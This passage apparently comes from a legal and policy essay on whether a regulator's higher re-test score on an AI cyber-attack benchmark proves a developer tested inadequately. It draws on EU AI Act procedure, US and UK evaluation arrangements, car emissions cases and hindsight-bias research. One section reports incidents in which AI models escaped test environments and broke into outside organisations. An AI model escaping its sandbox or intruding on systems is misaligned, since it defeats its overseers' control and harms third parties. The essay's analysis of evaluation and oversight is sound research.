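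The Commission would take a risk by withholding the transcripts. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a competition case, the Court of Justice treated access to the file as part of a company's right to defend itself, and explained when failing to disclose documents can undermine the Commission's case. A developer would have a strong argument that it can't defend itself against a test result without seeing how the testers got it.

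The developer could also try to reproduce the result, since it presumably still has the model. It would need the tasks, the scaffold, the token budget and the model settings. But the Commission would want to keep the tasks from the developer's staff, for the same reason it had the logging switched off. The outside technical experts seem to be the best solution, since they could read the transcripts, rerun a sample of the tasks and advise whether the score holds up, without revealing the tasks.

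A developer that wasn't allowed to log a re-test can probably still check it, but only late, through other people, and only if the Commission kept good logs, which the regulation doesn't expressly require. If the Commission wanted its result to hold up in court, it would save every transcript, the exact settings and the grading code, and put them on the file.

The developer also has to work fast. The Commission must give it at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, or about 15 working days, which is less than the 20 business days the Code of Practice suggests for a developer's own tests. The Commission can extend the deadline if the developer asks before it passes and gives good reasons. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, but supporting evidence can go in annexes that don't count towards the limit.

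The Commission itself has much longer and can impose a fine within five years of the conduct, or of the day the conduct ended if it was continuous. Requests for information, requests for access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings each restart the five-year period. The total normally can't exceed ten years, and time spent in court doesn't count.

The eight-month gap in the invented dispute is therefore short for this procedure. If a developer tested a model badly in January 2027, the Commission could still request access in 2031. By then, it could choose from four more years of scaffolds and prompting methods, and the limitation period does not correct for that progress.

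### What the EU has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies.

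Those requests came shortly after two serious incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this threat as new in connection with specific incidents.

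In October, it emerged that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

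By December 6, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This suggests that no Article 92 evaluation of either company's models was under way. The Commission had not announced one for any other developer.

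If the Commission finds the replies insufficient, it can use the compliance ground in Article 92, but a re-test won't necessarily follow. These cases concern what the models did while the companies were testing them, and Stanciuc reports that legal experts question whether the Act covers such behavior, because it exempts research activities. The Commission may also learn more from incident records than from testing the models again. The first case under the new powers could therefore leave the question of the 55% unaddressed.

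The AI Office may also struggle to run many re-tests. Reports of its size vary, partly because they may count different units or dates:

- Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives the figure of 36 for the unit that would use the new powers.
- Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports.
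- McNeil reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

Christoph cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A team of about 40 could test one model carefully, but it would find it much harder to re-test every major release while also reading documents, investigating incidents and preparing cases. The office also has help from a 60-member scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

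A public body may have to start its re-test months late because it has to wait for access to the model. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, but ENISA got access to Mythos 5 only three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). This delay is weak evidence of how fast a formal demand would work, because the Commission had no enforcement powers for much of that time and ENISA isn't the AI Office.

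The AI Office is still asking how in-depth evaluations should work in practice. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on November 27, it invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office asks what access evaluators should have, how long they should stay, what they may publish, and when the developer may redact their findings. The Commission can already demand employee-level access for its own evaluations under the implementing regulation, so the harder question seems to be how a good evaluator should use it.

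### The United States

The US government tests models with the developers' agreement. In August 2024, NIST's testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements can provide better access than a customer gets, but they are voluntary, so a developer can withdraw. The centre doesn't need an agreement to test models with public weights, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

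Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, set up another voluntary arrangement for cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works. National security agencies build classified benchmarks and use them to identify "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

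The White House had completed the testing framework by early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that the government invites developers to take part but doesn't compel them.

These tests come before release, so they aren't re-tests in the sense used here, but their timing makes it easier to judge whether a developer was careless. If a developer's test gave 20% and the government's gave 55% a week later on the same version of the model, eight months of progress in scaffolding couldn't explain the difference. The developer could still point to a larger budget or deeper access.

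The secrecy takes away much of that advantage. Outsiders can't compare a developer's published 20% with a classified result, or tell whether the two tests measured similar things. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standards and makes the final decision on which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside this arrangement can catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. This would help with technical mistakes, but it wouldn't by itself produce evidence that a developer could examine in an open dispute.

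None of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois gives a state official a general right to take a model and test it. Even the auditors that Illinois requires might look at test records without running the model.

A state attorney general could test the public version of a model as a customer. If that version carried out an attack, that might be enough to disprove a published claim that the model can't. An attorney general who sued could also ask the court to order the developer to hand over evidence. A judge might readily order the release of test logs. Access to the weights or to a helpful-only variant would be a much larger request, and the developer would probably fight it as a threat to its trade secrets and to security.

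### The United Kingdom

UK AISI also tests by agreement. It isn't a regulator, and it can't fine a developer for inadequate tests or force one to hand over a model. If it measured 55% on a test where the developer had reported 20%, it could tell the company, advise ministers or publish the result, subject to whatever it had agreed with the developer.

This arrangement makes it easier to find out what a model can do. A developer has less to fear from a tester that can't fine it, so it may be more willing to provide unreleased versions, explain how its safeguards work and help fix a broken test. The two teams can compare transcripts and discover that the 35-point gap came from a misconfigured tool. In a case before the Commission, the developer's lawyers would probably want to approve every such conversation.

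The weakness of access by agreement is that the developer helps set the conditions. It may offer a few days of access when the testers need weeks, or an API when they need the weights. UK AISI can complain or decline to test, but it can't order better access. A low score under those conditions wouldn't clear the developer. A regulator elsewhere that wanted to use a high score against the developer would have to establish whether it could obtain the transcripts, what the agreement allowed, and which version UK AISI tested.

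## The view that a higher re-test score proves the developer's tests were inadequate

If the regulator in the invented dispute gets its access and measures 55%, the simplest case it could bring is that the model had the ability and the developer missed it. On this view, failing to find the ability is itself the violation, even if a competent team would have missed it too. The argument below is a reconstruction, not the stated position of any regulator, evaluator or campaign group.

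1. The model already had the ability on the day the developer released it.
2. The developer had a duty to find out whether the model had abilities like this one.
3. People who want to misuse the model can afford to spend what the regulator spent.
4. The developer had more access to the model, more money and more knowledge of it than any outsider.
5. The developer didn't find the ability.
6. Therefore the developer's tests were inadequate, and it broke its duty.

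The claim about release day rests on the fact that a model's weights don't change after release unless the developer retrains it, whereas a person who fails an exam and later passes it may have studied in between. The regulator's scaffold and extra tokens don't change the weights either, so in some sense the model could already do on release day whatever it did in the re-test.

The claim about money is also plausible, because the regulator's estimated $150 per attempt is well within the means of a criminal gang.

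The developer built the model and can train it further at any time, while an outsider can usually at best match the developer's access, as the Commission can by demanding employee-level access. If an outsider quickly finds a problem, the developer will therefore struggle to argue that nobody could have noticed it. But a security agency may know more about cyber-attacks than an AI company does, and a regulator with eight months for testing has more time than a team with a launch date.

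### Why weak testing could pay

Another, more practical argument for the view is that developers gain from weak testing if nobody penalises it. They save little on the tests themselves, about $50,000 in the invented dispute. They gain more from a low score, which lets them release the model on time and without expensive safeguards.

Suppose a developer would face €100 million in delays and safeguards if its model were shown to cross the threshold, and a thorough test has a 30% chance of showing this. Thorough testing then has an expected cost of €30 million. A developer that tests weakly pays only if the regulator re-tests that model and wins its case. If the regulator re-tests one model in five and always detects a crossing, the fine has to exceed €500 million for thorough testing to be cheaper. If the regulator must also prove carelessness, and succeeds half the time, the fine has to exceed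 €1 billion. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

This calculation leaves out a lot, including the developer's reputation, its wish not to help criminals, and the safeguards it would probably have to add after the re-test anyway. But it shows why someone might not want to make the regulator prove carelessness.

A penalty encourages better testing only if better testing makes the penalty less likely. If a regulator can always get a higher score by spending more on the re-test, it can fine a developer that tested thoroughly as easily as one that barely tested. Neither developer would have much reason to improve its tests.

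### Car recalls without proof of fault

American law already applies something like this view to car emissions. Section 207(c)(1) of the Clean Air Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, covers cars that fail the emission standards in actual use. If the Environmental Protection Agency determines that a "substantial number" of some type of car fail despite proper maintenance and use, it must require the manufacturer to submit a plan for fixing them at the manufacturer's expense. The manufacturer can contest the finding at a public hearing. The provision doesn't mention negligence or intent.

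Congress created this power in 1970, after pre-sale tests had poorly predicted pollution on the road. Chief Judge Wright (1980), in *Chrysler Corporation, Petitioner, v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, describes a government study of cars in use in the spring of 1968. All were types that had passed the official tests, but more than half failed the standard for hydrocarbons or carbon monoxide.

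Wright's opinion decided the first contested recall to reach the courts. Chrysler had sold about 208,000 cars of the 1975 model year whose pollution controls worked only if a mechanic set the fuel-air mixture very precisely. The prototypes passed, but in EPA tests of randomly selected cars in four cities, 85% exceeded the limit of 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and the average was over 48 grams. In another programme, 90% of the cars failed as their owners brought them in, and 25% failed after testers adjusted them to Chrysler's specifications.

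Chrysler wanted the EPA to judge it by the adjusted cars, arguing that a badly adjusted car wasn't "properly maintained". The court refused, partly because Chrysler's reading would let a manufacturer prescribe maintenance that hardly anyone could carry out and bear no responsibility for the results, as long as its cars passed the initial tests. Someone who thinks the 55% proves a breach could make a similar argument against a developer that tests a model at 2.5 million tokens and sells it to people who use 50 million.

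But fault mattered more in the case than the statute's wording suggests. Because mechanics had made the bad adjustments, the EPA accepted that it had to show that Chrysler was mainly responsible for them. It argued that Chrysler should have foreseen the problem and could have avoided it, for example with an air pump that cost about $50 per car. So when other people had helped cause the failure, the EPA had to consider what the manufacturer should have known.

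In the invented dispute, the other people are those who wrote the regulator's scaffold. By the same reasoning, the regulator would have to show that the developer should have foreseen scaffolds of that quality. That might not be very hard, because the EU's Code of Practice already lists new tools among the reasons to update a safety report.

A recall is also a repair, not a fine. Its closest equivalent in AI is the Commission's power to request safeguards or a recall, which doesn't depend on fault either. The car rule therefore supports using the 55% to get better safeguards much more than it supports punishing the developer. A repair order can still deter, because a typical recall can cost millions of dollars and damage the manufacturer's reputation, as He and Jin (2017) note in *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program*.

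He and Jin also found that in the early years manufacturers could easily discredit regulators' data. One lesson they draw from the Chrysler recall is that regulators should document every step and let the manufacturer oversee the testing. Chrysler's staff had helped test the cars in the before-and-after programme. The EU's rules on logging take the opposite approach.

### The Hyundai and Kia case

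The best-known re-test of fuel economy ended in a large penalty. It concerned "road load force", the total force that slows a moving car, including wind resistance and friction in the drivetrain. According to EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014), manufacturers measure this force by driving the car to a high speed on an outdoor track, putting it in neutral and recording how quickly it slows down. The laboratory then uses the result to set the resistance of the rollers on which it tests the car's emissions. If the road load figure is too low, the car meets less resistance on the rollers than on the road, so it burns less fuel in the test.

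The EPA tested 150 to 200 vehicles a year, about 15% of the possible configurations, according to an agency release reprinted in the National Law Review. It chose some at random and others for reasons such as consumer complaints, which it had received about Hyundai. In 2012 it ran its own coastdown tests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2014) puts the actual road load of the tested Hyundai and Kia cars at roughly 14–54% above what the companies had reported.

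The EPA then looked into how the companies had obtained their figures. According to the complaint, they had:

- used runs with a tailwind, when they should have used runs in both directions;
- picked favourable results instead of averaging a larger set;
- tested only at temperatures that let the cars coast farther and faster;
- specially prepared the tyres.

In November 2012 Hyundai and Kia lowered their mileage ratings and began to reimburse owners. Most ratings fell by one or two miles per gallon, according to the EPA, but the Kia Soul's highway rating fell from 34 to 28.

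Two years later, the companies agreed to a $100 million civil penalty, the largest under the Clean Air Act at the time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Reaches Settlement with Hyundai And Kia* adds that they gave up 4.75 million greenhouse gas credits, worth an estimated $200 million or more, and agreed to spend about $50 million to prevent further violations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Consent Decree* (2014) also required them to audit their newer cars using the same protocol as the original tests, and the staff who ran the audits weren't allowed to know the original results.

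Hyundai and Kia denied the violations and admitted no liability. Automotive News' *Hyundai, Kia agree to $350M U.S. settlement over inflated mileage claims* (2014) reports that Hyundai blamed a data processing error and its own interpretation of rules that gave carmakers "broad latitude" over temperature, tyres and road surfaces. A developer accused of weak elicitation would probably make a similar defence.

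The federal government sued the companies, claiming that about 1.2 million cars didn't match the specifications in their certificates, which manufacturers need before they can sell a car in the United States. As Judge Chutkan (2015) explains in *United States of America et al v. Hyundai Motor Company et al*, the EPA treats such a car as having no certificate at all, so the mismatch was a violation however the companies had tested. California also sued, but its claim depended on how the companies had tested, because it alleged that they hadn't used an accepted test protocol.

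The federal claim is the closest precedent for treating the 55% as a breach in itself. The legal maximum of $37,500 per car would have come to about $44 billion, but the federal share of the settlement was about $79 per car. California's law set a penalty of $50 per car, and the state's share of $6,343,400 equals that penalty for 126,868 cars, which fits the "over 126,000" in the complaint. A settlement doesn't show why the parties chose a figure, but the federal government clearly didn't insist on anything near the maximum.

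Other discrepancies have led to corrections. When an audit of the Mercedes C300 4-matic gave different results from the company's, both Mercedes and the EPA tested again, and the agency required new labels with lower mileage.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A developer could manipulate a cyber test in much the way the complaint describes. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low danger score, as Hyundai and Kia benefited from a low road load. The developer could run the suite with five different scaffolds and report only the lowest score. A higher re-test score would then be a good reason to demand the records of every run, which would prove more than the score itself.

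The effect on competitors is also similar. In *Remarks For Attorney General Eric H. Holder, Jr. Press Conference Announcing Settlement*, Holder accused the companies of "cherry-picking data" and said honest carmakers may spend more on efficiency and still lose sales to rivals with inflated figures. A developer that tests thoroughly may likewise release its model later than one that doesn't.

The comparison fails because the tests measure different kinds of quantity. Road load has an approximately correct value, so two competent teams that coast the same car in both directions and average the runs should get similar figures. The extra 54% the EPA found did not come from trying harder. A model's score has no known ceiling, and a larger budget can keep raising it. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which elicitation affected performance on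 some tasks much more than the choice of model version did.

A carmaker also has a set test cycle. If the EPA made a Hyundai Elantra pull a trailer up a mountain, the car would burn far more fuel than its label indicates, but the label would still be correct because the law specifies how to measure mileage. The developer in the invented dispute has no such rule to establish whether 50 million tokens represents ordinary or extreme use.

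The EPA once wrote a rule for cars that resembles a search for the worst case. Starting with the 1981 model year, prototypes and new cars had to pass its tests however a mechanic set the engine within its physically adjustable range. Manufacturers could find and test the worst setting because an engine's adjustment screws have a limited range, but nobody knows what the worst setting of a language model is. The EPA also announced the rule in January 1979, which gave manufacturers time to prepare.

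Emissions law limits the product itself. A car that exceeds 15 grams per mile is over the limit regardless of who tested it or how well. The EU and state laws on AI don't set a maximum score for a released model, so the regulator has to find the violation in the developer's testing or in what the developer said about the model.

### The missing premise

The strongest reply to the argument is that the developer's tests could have been adequate even if the model already had the ability on release day. Similarly, a surveyor who drills ten dry holes in a field that has oil under it hasn't necessarily surveyed it badly.

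The claims about attackers' budgets and the developer's advantages don't fill this gap, because they ignore when the regulator's method became available. Attackers can afford that method today. At release, the developer may have had more money than any of them, but it couldn't use a scaffold that nobody had invented. In the earlier formula, the model stays the same while P, the set of procedures that people can carry out, grows. The 55% result shows that C(m) is at least 55% with today's procedures. The argument holds only if the regulator's procedure, or one about as good, was already in P when the developer ran its test.

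Either of two further premises would make the argument work:

- **Strict responsibility:** a developer answers for any dangerous ability that attackers can get out of its model, even if nobody could have found it before release.
- **Findability:** a competent team with the developer's resources, using methods available at the time, would have found the ability.

Under strict responsibility, a sound re-test is enough to hold the developer responsible. This rule would push developers to leave wider safety margins, which some people may consider its main purpose. But it would require a new law, since the EU can fine a developer only for intent or negligence. Strict responsibility is easier to defend for repairs, as with car recalls, than for fines over something the developer couldn't have known.

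Asking whether the developer could have found the ability at release is close to applying the duty of reasonable care described earlier, so the 55% score is only part of the proof. The developer probably could have found it if most of the extra 35 points came from more tokens, which anyone could have bought on release day, but probably not if most came from the newer scaffold. The score doesn't show which contributed more, and people who already know the result tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee.

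A legislature could also compromise by presuming, after a sound re-test, that the developer could have found what the re-test found, and letting the developer disprove it. The developer has the test logs and knows which methods it considered, so it can produce this evidence more easily than the regulator can. This would deal with much of the incentive problem, because a developer that tested weakly and kept poor records would lose, while one that could show a serious search would have a defence.

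## The view that a higher score shows only greater effort

A presumption against the developer makes sense only if careful developers rarely face a higher re-test score. People who think a higher score reflects only greater effort expect nearly every developer to face one, because every test ends at some point and a later test can go further. Suppose a second regulator tests the same model a year after the first, with 500 million tokens per attempt and a newer scaffold, and gets 70%. If the first regulator's 55% proved that the developer had tested badly, the second regulator's result would prove the same about the first regulator.

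### Why later tests tend to score higher

Let D be the set of procedures the developer tried and R the set the regulator tried. The regulator can repeat the developer's procedures and then add its own, so R can contain everything in D. In that case:

maximum of S(m, p) over R ≥ maximum of S(m, p) over D

Chance aside, a regulator that works this way will at least match the developer's best score, however good the developer's procedures were. It also tests later, when people have published more methods.

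"Nearly always higher" is still too strong for some kinds of task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of AI security agents that takes cost into account, found that success on the Cybench hacking exercises rose with spending and tokens, although the gains were "far from uniform". On BOTS v1, a test of defensive work, more expensive runs did not necessarily do better. The argument therefore works best for attack tasks like those in the invented dispute, where a bigger budget typically lets the model explore more and gives it more chances to recover.

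If a regulator can beat the scores of both careful and careless developers, a higher re-test score is poor evidence of carelessness. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, gives the general rule that an outcome supports one side's story to the extent that it is more likely under that story than under the other side's. Suppose 30% of developers test carelessly, and a regulator can beat the scores of 95% of the careless ones and 90% of the careful ones. A higher re-test score then raises the probability that a developer was careless from 30% to only 31%. If the regulator fined every developer whose score it beat, more than two thirds of those fined would be careful.

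The regulator may learn more from the size of the gap. If 40% of careless developers but only 10% of careful ones would have a gap of 35 points or more, finding such a gap would raise the probability that a developer was careless from 30% to 63%. These rates are invented, and without real ones a regulator can't say how strongly a gap that large suggests carelessness.

### Judging a test after seeing the result

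Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than it was before. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how it affects judgments of negligence. In the study, 76 Stanford undergraduates each heard a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city had to decide whether to pay someone to operate the bridge in winter, when ice or loose boats might jam under it and cause a flood.

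One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to have an operator. Another group heard it at a trial, after the city had gone without one and a flood had damaged a bakery. Six witnesses gave essentially the same testimony in both versions.

An operator cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so participants were to favour the operator only if they thought the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. This rule comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who held that a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the injury times the loss. The judge in the recording told the trial group to use only what the city knew when it made its decision.

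In the planning group, 24% wanted to hire the operator. In the trial group, 57.7% held the city liable for not hiring one. A third group also heard the trial, but the judge warned them that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently. The warnings made almost no difference, as 56.0% of this group held the city liable.

The experiment was small, and the students decided alone, without a jury's discussion or any instruction on the burden of proof. Among students who reached the same decision, probability estimates barely differed between the groups. Some students may therefore have decided whom to blame first and then chosen a probability to match. Jurors who reasoned this way could still treat a developer unfairly.

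Later evidence mostly supports hindsight bias, but it is uneven. Kamin and Rachlinski built on a 1975 study by Baruch Fischhoff. FORRT's replication record for that study, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success with 890 participants and two failures. Later experiments with a similar flood story again found that people who knew about the flood judged the defendant more negligent.

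Hindsight bias affects professional judges too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment in which Oeberst and Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case, with or without its outcome. The judges who knew the outcome rated it as more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. But when the researchers asked whether harm in general had been foreseeable, they found no significant difference between the groups. This could be because the question was vague. If the broader question does reduce the bias, a court would do better to ask whether it was foreseeable that a larger budget would raise the score a lot than to ask whether a score of 55% was foreseeable.

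Researchers have had mixed success in reducing hindsight bias. *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* describes an experiment with 157 American state judges. Auditing is fairly close to AI testing, because an auditor also makes a limited number of checks and is blamed if a problem turns up later. The judges showed the bias, and one of two methods for reducing it worked. Conklin (2022), in *I Knew It All Along*, says that asking the judges to consider alternative outcomes made no difference.

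Conklin proposed giving the warning before people hear the facts. He gave each of 132 online participants one of two short cases in which somebody had been hurt, and asked how likely the defendant's behaviour had been to cause injury. The average answer was 56.0% without a warning and 41.9% with one. But no group judged the cases without knowing the outcome, so we can't tell whether 41.9% was the right answer or the warning lowered people's estimates too much.

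An early warning would come too late for Commission officials who ran the re-test themselves, or for a judge who reads "55%" on the first page of the file. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had at the time, although they concede that this can't work in a famous case. A regulator could get much of that benefit by writing down its assessment of the developer's test records before it starts the re-test. The EU procedure suits this because an evaluation on the compliance ground must follow a request for information.

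Hiding the result from the court altogether would go too far. *Hindsight Evidence* discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, a 1988 case in which a police officer shot a driver who was reaching into his coat and turned out to be unarmed. Most of the appeals judges thought the jury shouldn't know the driver was unarmed, because the officer couldn't have known it. The dissenters thought this fact could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

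A re-test can check a developer's explanation for its model's failure. If the developer says the tasks were far beyond the model, but the regulator's transcripts show attempts succeeding a few commands after the token limit used in the developer's test, that explanation looks doubtful.

### The state of the art on which day?

Article 55 requires protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" but doesn't specify the date at which the state of the art is assessed. If it meant the date of the re-test, a test that was lawful in January could become unlawful by September without the developer doing anything. The sensible reading is that a regulator must judge a test by the state of the art when it was run, even if better methods later oblige the developer to update its safety report.

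Even so, the exact date can be hard to choose. A developer might finish its tests in January and release the model in March, while somebody publishes a much better scaffold in early February. If only the test date counted, developers would have a reason to test early and stop looking for better methods. It seems fairer to use the release date, with some allowance for the time needed to try new methods.

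Developers could also appeal to legal certainty, a principle of EU law under which people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. Diaz Abad (2023), in *Case law of the CJEU on the Rule of Law*, quotes the Court of Justice's 2017 *Vaditrans* judgment, under which nobody can be guilty of an offence for something that wasn't an offence when they did it, and EU legislation must clearly define offences and their penalties. American law has a related requirement of fair notice.

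The judgment concerns criminal offences, but according to a summary by the legal research service Lexploria, the Court has also applied the principle to fines the Commission imposes on companies in competition cases. Lexploria also reports that, in another case about an inspection agency that had issued false certificates, the Court required "a clear and unambiguous legal basis" for any penalty.

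Even so, the law need not specify a token budget. In Case C-590/24, the EU Court of Justice considered a national rule that required impartiality without listing criteria for it and carried a criminal penalty. The Court accepted such a rule as long as the people bound by it could work out clearly enough, from its wording and its ordinary interpretation, what would make them liable. "State of the art" could probably pass that test. A developer would do better to argue that, on any reading of Article 55, it could not have foreseen in January that the Commission would judge it by a scaffold from September.

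### Repairs from the re-test, fines from the records

People who hold this view don't have to ignore the 55%. They can propose that the regulator use it to make the model safer and look elsewhere for proof of fault. In the invented dispute, that would go roughly like this:

1. The regulator sends the developer the result and the transcripts, and asks for fixes. If the risk is serious enough, it requests measures under Article 93.
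2. The developer tests the model again with the new methods and updates its safety report.
3. The regulator demands the records of the original test.
4. It imposes a fine only if those records prove a breach without the help of the 55%.

If the records show that three quarters of the failed attempts hit the 2.5-million-token limit while the model was still making progress, the developer had a good reason to try a larger budget before release. If nearly all the failed attempts instead ended with the model repeating itself without making progress, the budget looks much more reasonable, even though the regulator's score is the same in both cases.

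Two trade associations asked for something like the beginning of this process in April 2026, when they commented on the Commission's draft rules for evaluations. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) argues that the Commission should treat access to a model as a last resort, for when documents aren't enough. BSA (2026), a software association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted a structured dialogue before any request for access, and a right to an oral hearing. Neither association takes a position on whether a higher re-test score can prove a breach, so neither should be counted as holding the whole view. Both also have an interest in fewer intrusive re-tests.

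The European Commission didn't make the dialogue compulsory, and its final rules provide for written observations. CCIA Europe had also wanted the Commission to reopen closed cases only when it discovers significant new evidence. The final rules let it reopen a case for several reasons, including that the measures it requested don't work or that the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. A developer that fixes its model after a re-test therefore can't be sure it has escaped a fine.

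The proposal's obvious weakness is that it rewards developers for keeping poor records. If only the records can prove a breach, a company might prefer not to log why its attempts failed, so a regulator would need to treat missing records as a violation in itself. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act partly meets this need by obliging developers to document their adversarial testing, but a developer could comply with a thin summary unless the Commission insists on detailed logs.

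### When the extra effort was cheap

The main reply to this view is that some of the regulator's extra effort was cheap, well known and standard when the developer ran its test. Anyone could have bought more tokens, and the Future of Life Institute had already found flexible token limits in developers' reports. The regulator may have tried harder, but that is a poor excuse for the developer if the extra effort was easy to make.

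Hand's formula shows how much effort is enough. Its reasoning applies here, although it isn't the EU's legal test. At the prices assumed earlier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt would have cost the developer about $50,000. If releasing the model with weak safeguards would cause $10 million of harm, the larger test is worth running as long as it has more than a 0.5% chance of revealing the problem. Going from 50 million to 500 million tokens would cost about another $480,000, and would need a chance of nearly 5% to be worthwhile. At some point the next increase costs more than the harm it can be expected to prevent, so a duty to search harder can have a limit.

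The argument from hindsight is also weaker when precautions are cheap. In the drawbridge experiment the cutoff was 10%, and the two most popular estimates were 5% and 15%, so a modest shift in someone's estimate could reverse their verdict. If a cheaper precaution lowered the cutoff to 0.5%, a judge whose estimate rose from 5% to 15% after seeing the re-test would reach the same verdict.

A higher score can show more than greater effort. If the developer could have found most of the extra 35 points by spending $50,000 on tokens, or by using a helpful-only variant it already had, the regulator's greater effort does not excuse the developer's lower score. The view also cannot explain a regulator getting 55% with the developer's own budget and tools, because that regulator made no greater effort.

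The view remains strong when the higher score comes from a scaffold invented months after release. It's harder to say what a developer should have done about a method that existed at release but hardly anyone used, such as a scaffold from a paper published two weeks earlier.

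## The view that only a test fixed in advance can show a violation

On this view, a regulator should publish a minimum test, require every developer to run it before release, and repeat it later. The published rule could settle beforehand whether, for example, a developer has to try a scaffold from a two-week-old paper. The developer breaks the law if it didn't run the test, or if its reported result can't be reproduced within a stated tolerance. Anything the regulator finds by other methods may be a reason to demand safeguards, but it doesn't show that the developer tested badly.

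### What the rule would have to fix

For the cyber-attack suite in the invented dispute, a complete protocol might look like this:

- Tasks: 71 capture-the-flag exercises of stated types and difficulty.
- Model: the version the developer plans to release, plus a helpful-only variant if the developer has one.
- Scaffold: a named public one, in a numbered version.
- Budget: 2.5 million tokens per attempt, counting everything the model reads and writes.
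- Attempts: five per task, all of which the developer must report.
- Scoring: the average success rate, with a person reading a sample of transcripts to look for cheating.
- Tolerance: the regulator's score may be up to eight points above the developer's.

If the rule left out any of these, the two sides could argue over it. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), prompt formats, inference settings and the environment a model runs in are all part of what a test measures, and a failure may come from a broken test set-up. If the rule named the tasks but not the scaffold, one honest team could report 20% and another 35%.

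Suppose the developer reports 20% under this protocol. If the regulator repeats the test and gets 26%, there is no violation, but at 29% the developer has to explain the difference. The tolerance limits only how far the regulator's result can exceed the developer's, because there is no need to punish a developer for reporting more danger than the regulator found. The size of the tolerance depends partly on statistics.

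A result outside the tolerance shows that something went wrong, but the regulator may have made the mistake. The law could hold the developer responsible anyway, or it could presume a violation and let the developer use its logs to rebut that presumption. The presumption seems fairer, as long as the developer has to keep the logs, the scaffold and the exact version of the model. Otherwise the developer could defeat any repeat test by deleting one of them.

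The advantage of this view is that nobody has to guess what a careful company would have foreseen. A judge only has to check what the developer ran, and the developer can check the same thing before launch. The drawback is that a developer could see most of its failed attempts hit the 2.5-million-token limit in the middle of a promising attack, report 20%, and still not be in violation.

### The seat belts that failed the government's test

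American courts have sometimes stopped a regulator from choosing the conditions of a test after the company has run it. In *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation* (1998), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned a recall of about 91,000 Chrysler Cirrus and Dodge Stratus cars.

It concerned Standard 210, a rule of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on the anchorages that hold seat belts to a car. A tester pulls on the belt through an L-shaped metal block that stands in for a human pelvis. The anchorage has to withstand a force that rises to 3,000 pounds over thirty seconds and stays there for another ten. The standard didn't specify where on the seat to put the block.

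Chrysler tested its design in November 1993 with the block against the seat back, and certified the cars in March 1995. That July, NHTSA hired a laboratory to test a Cirrus. The laboratory moved the block forward, away from the seat back, to keep the buckles and webbing from breaking, though the standard allowed it to replace the webbing with wire rope instead. One of the rear anchorages failed after about 24 seconds, at 2,829 pounds.

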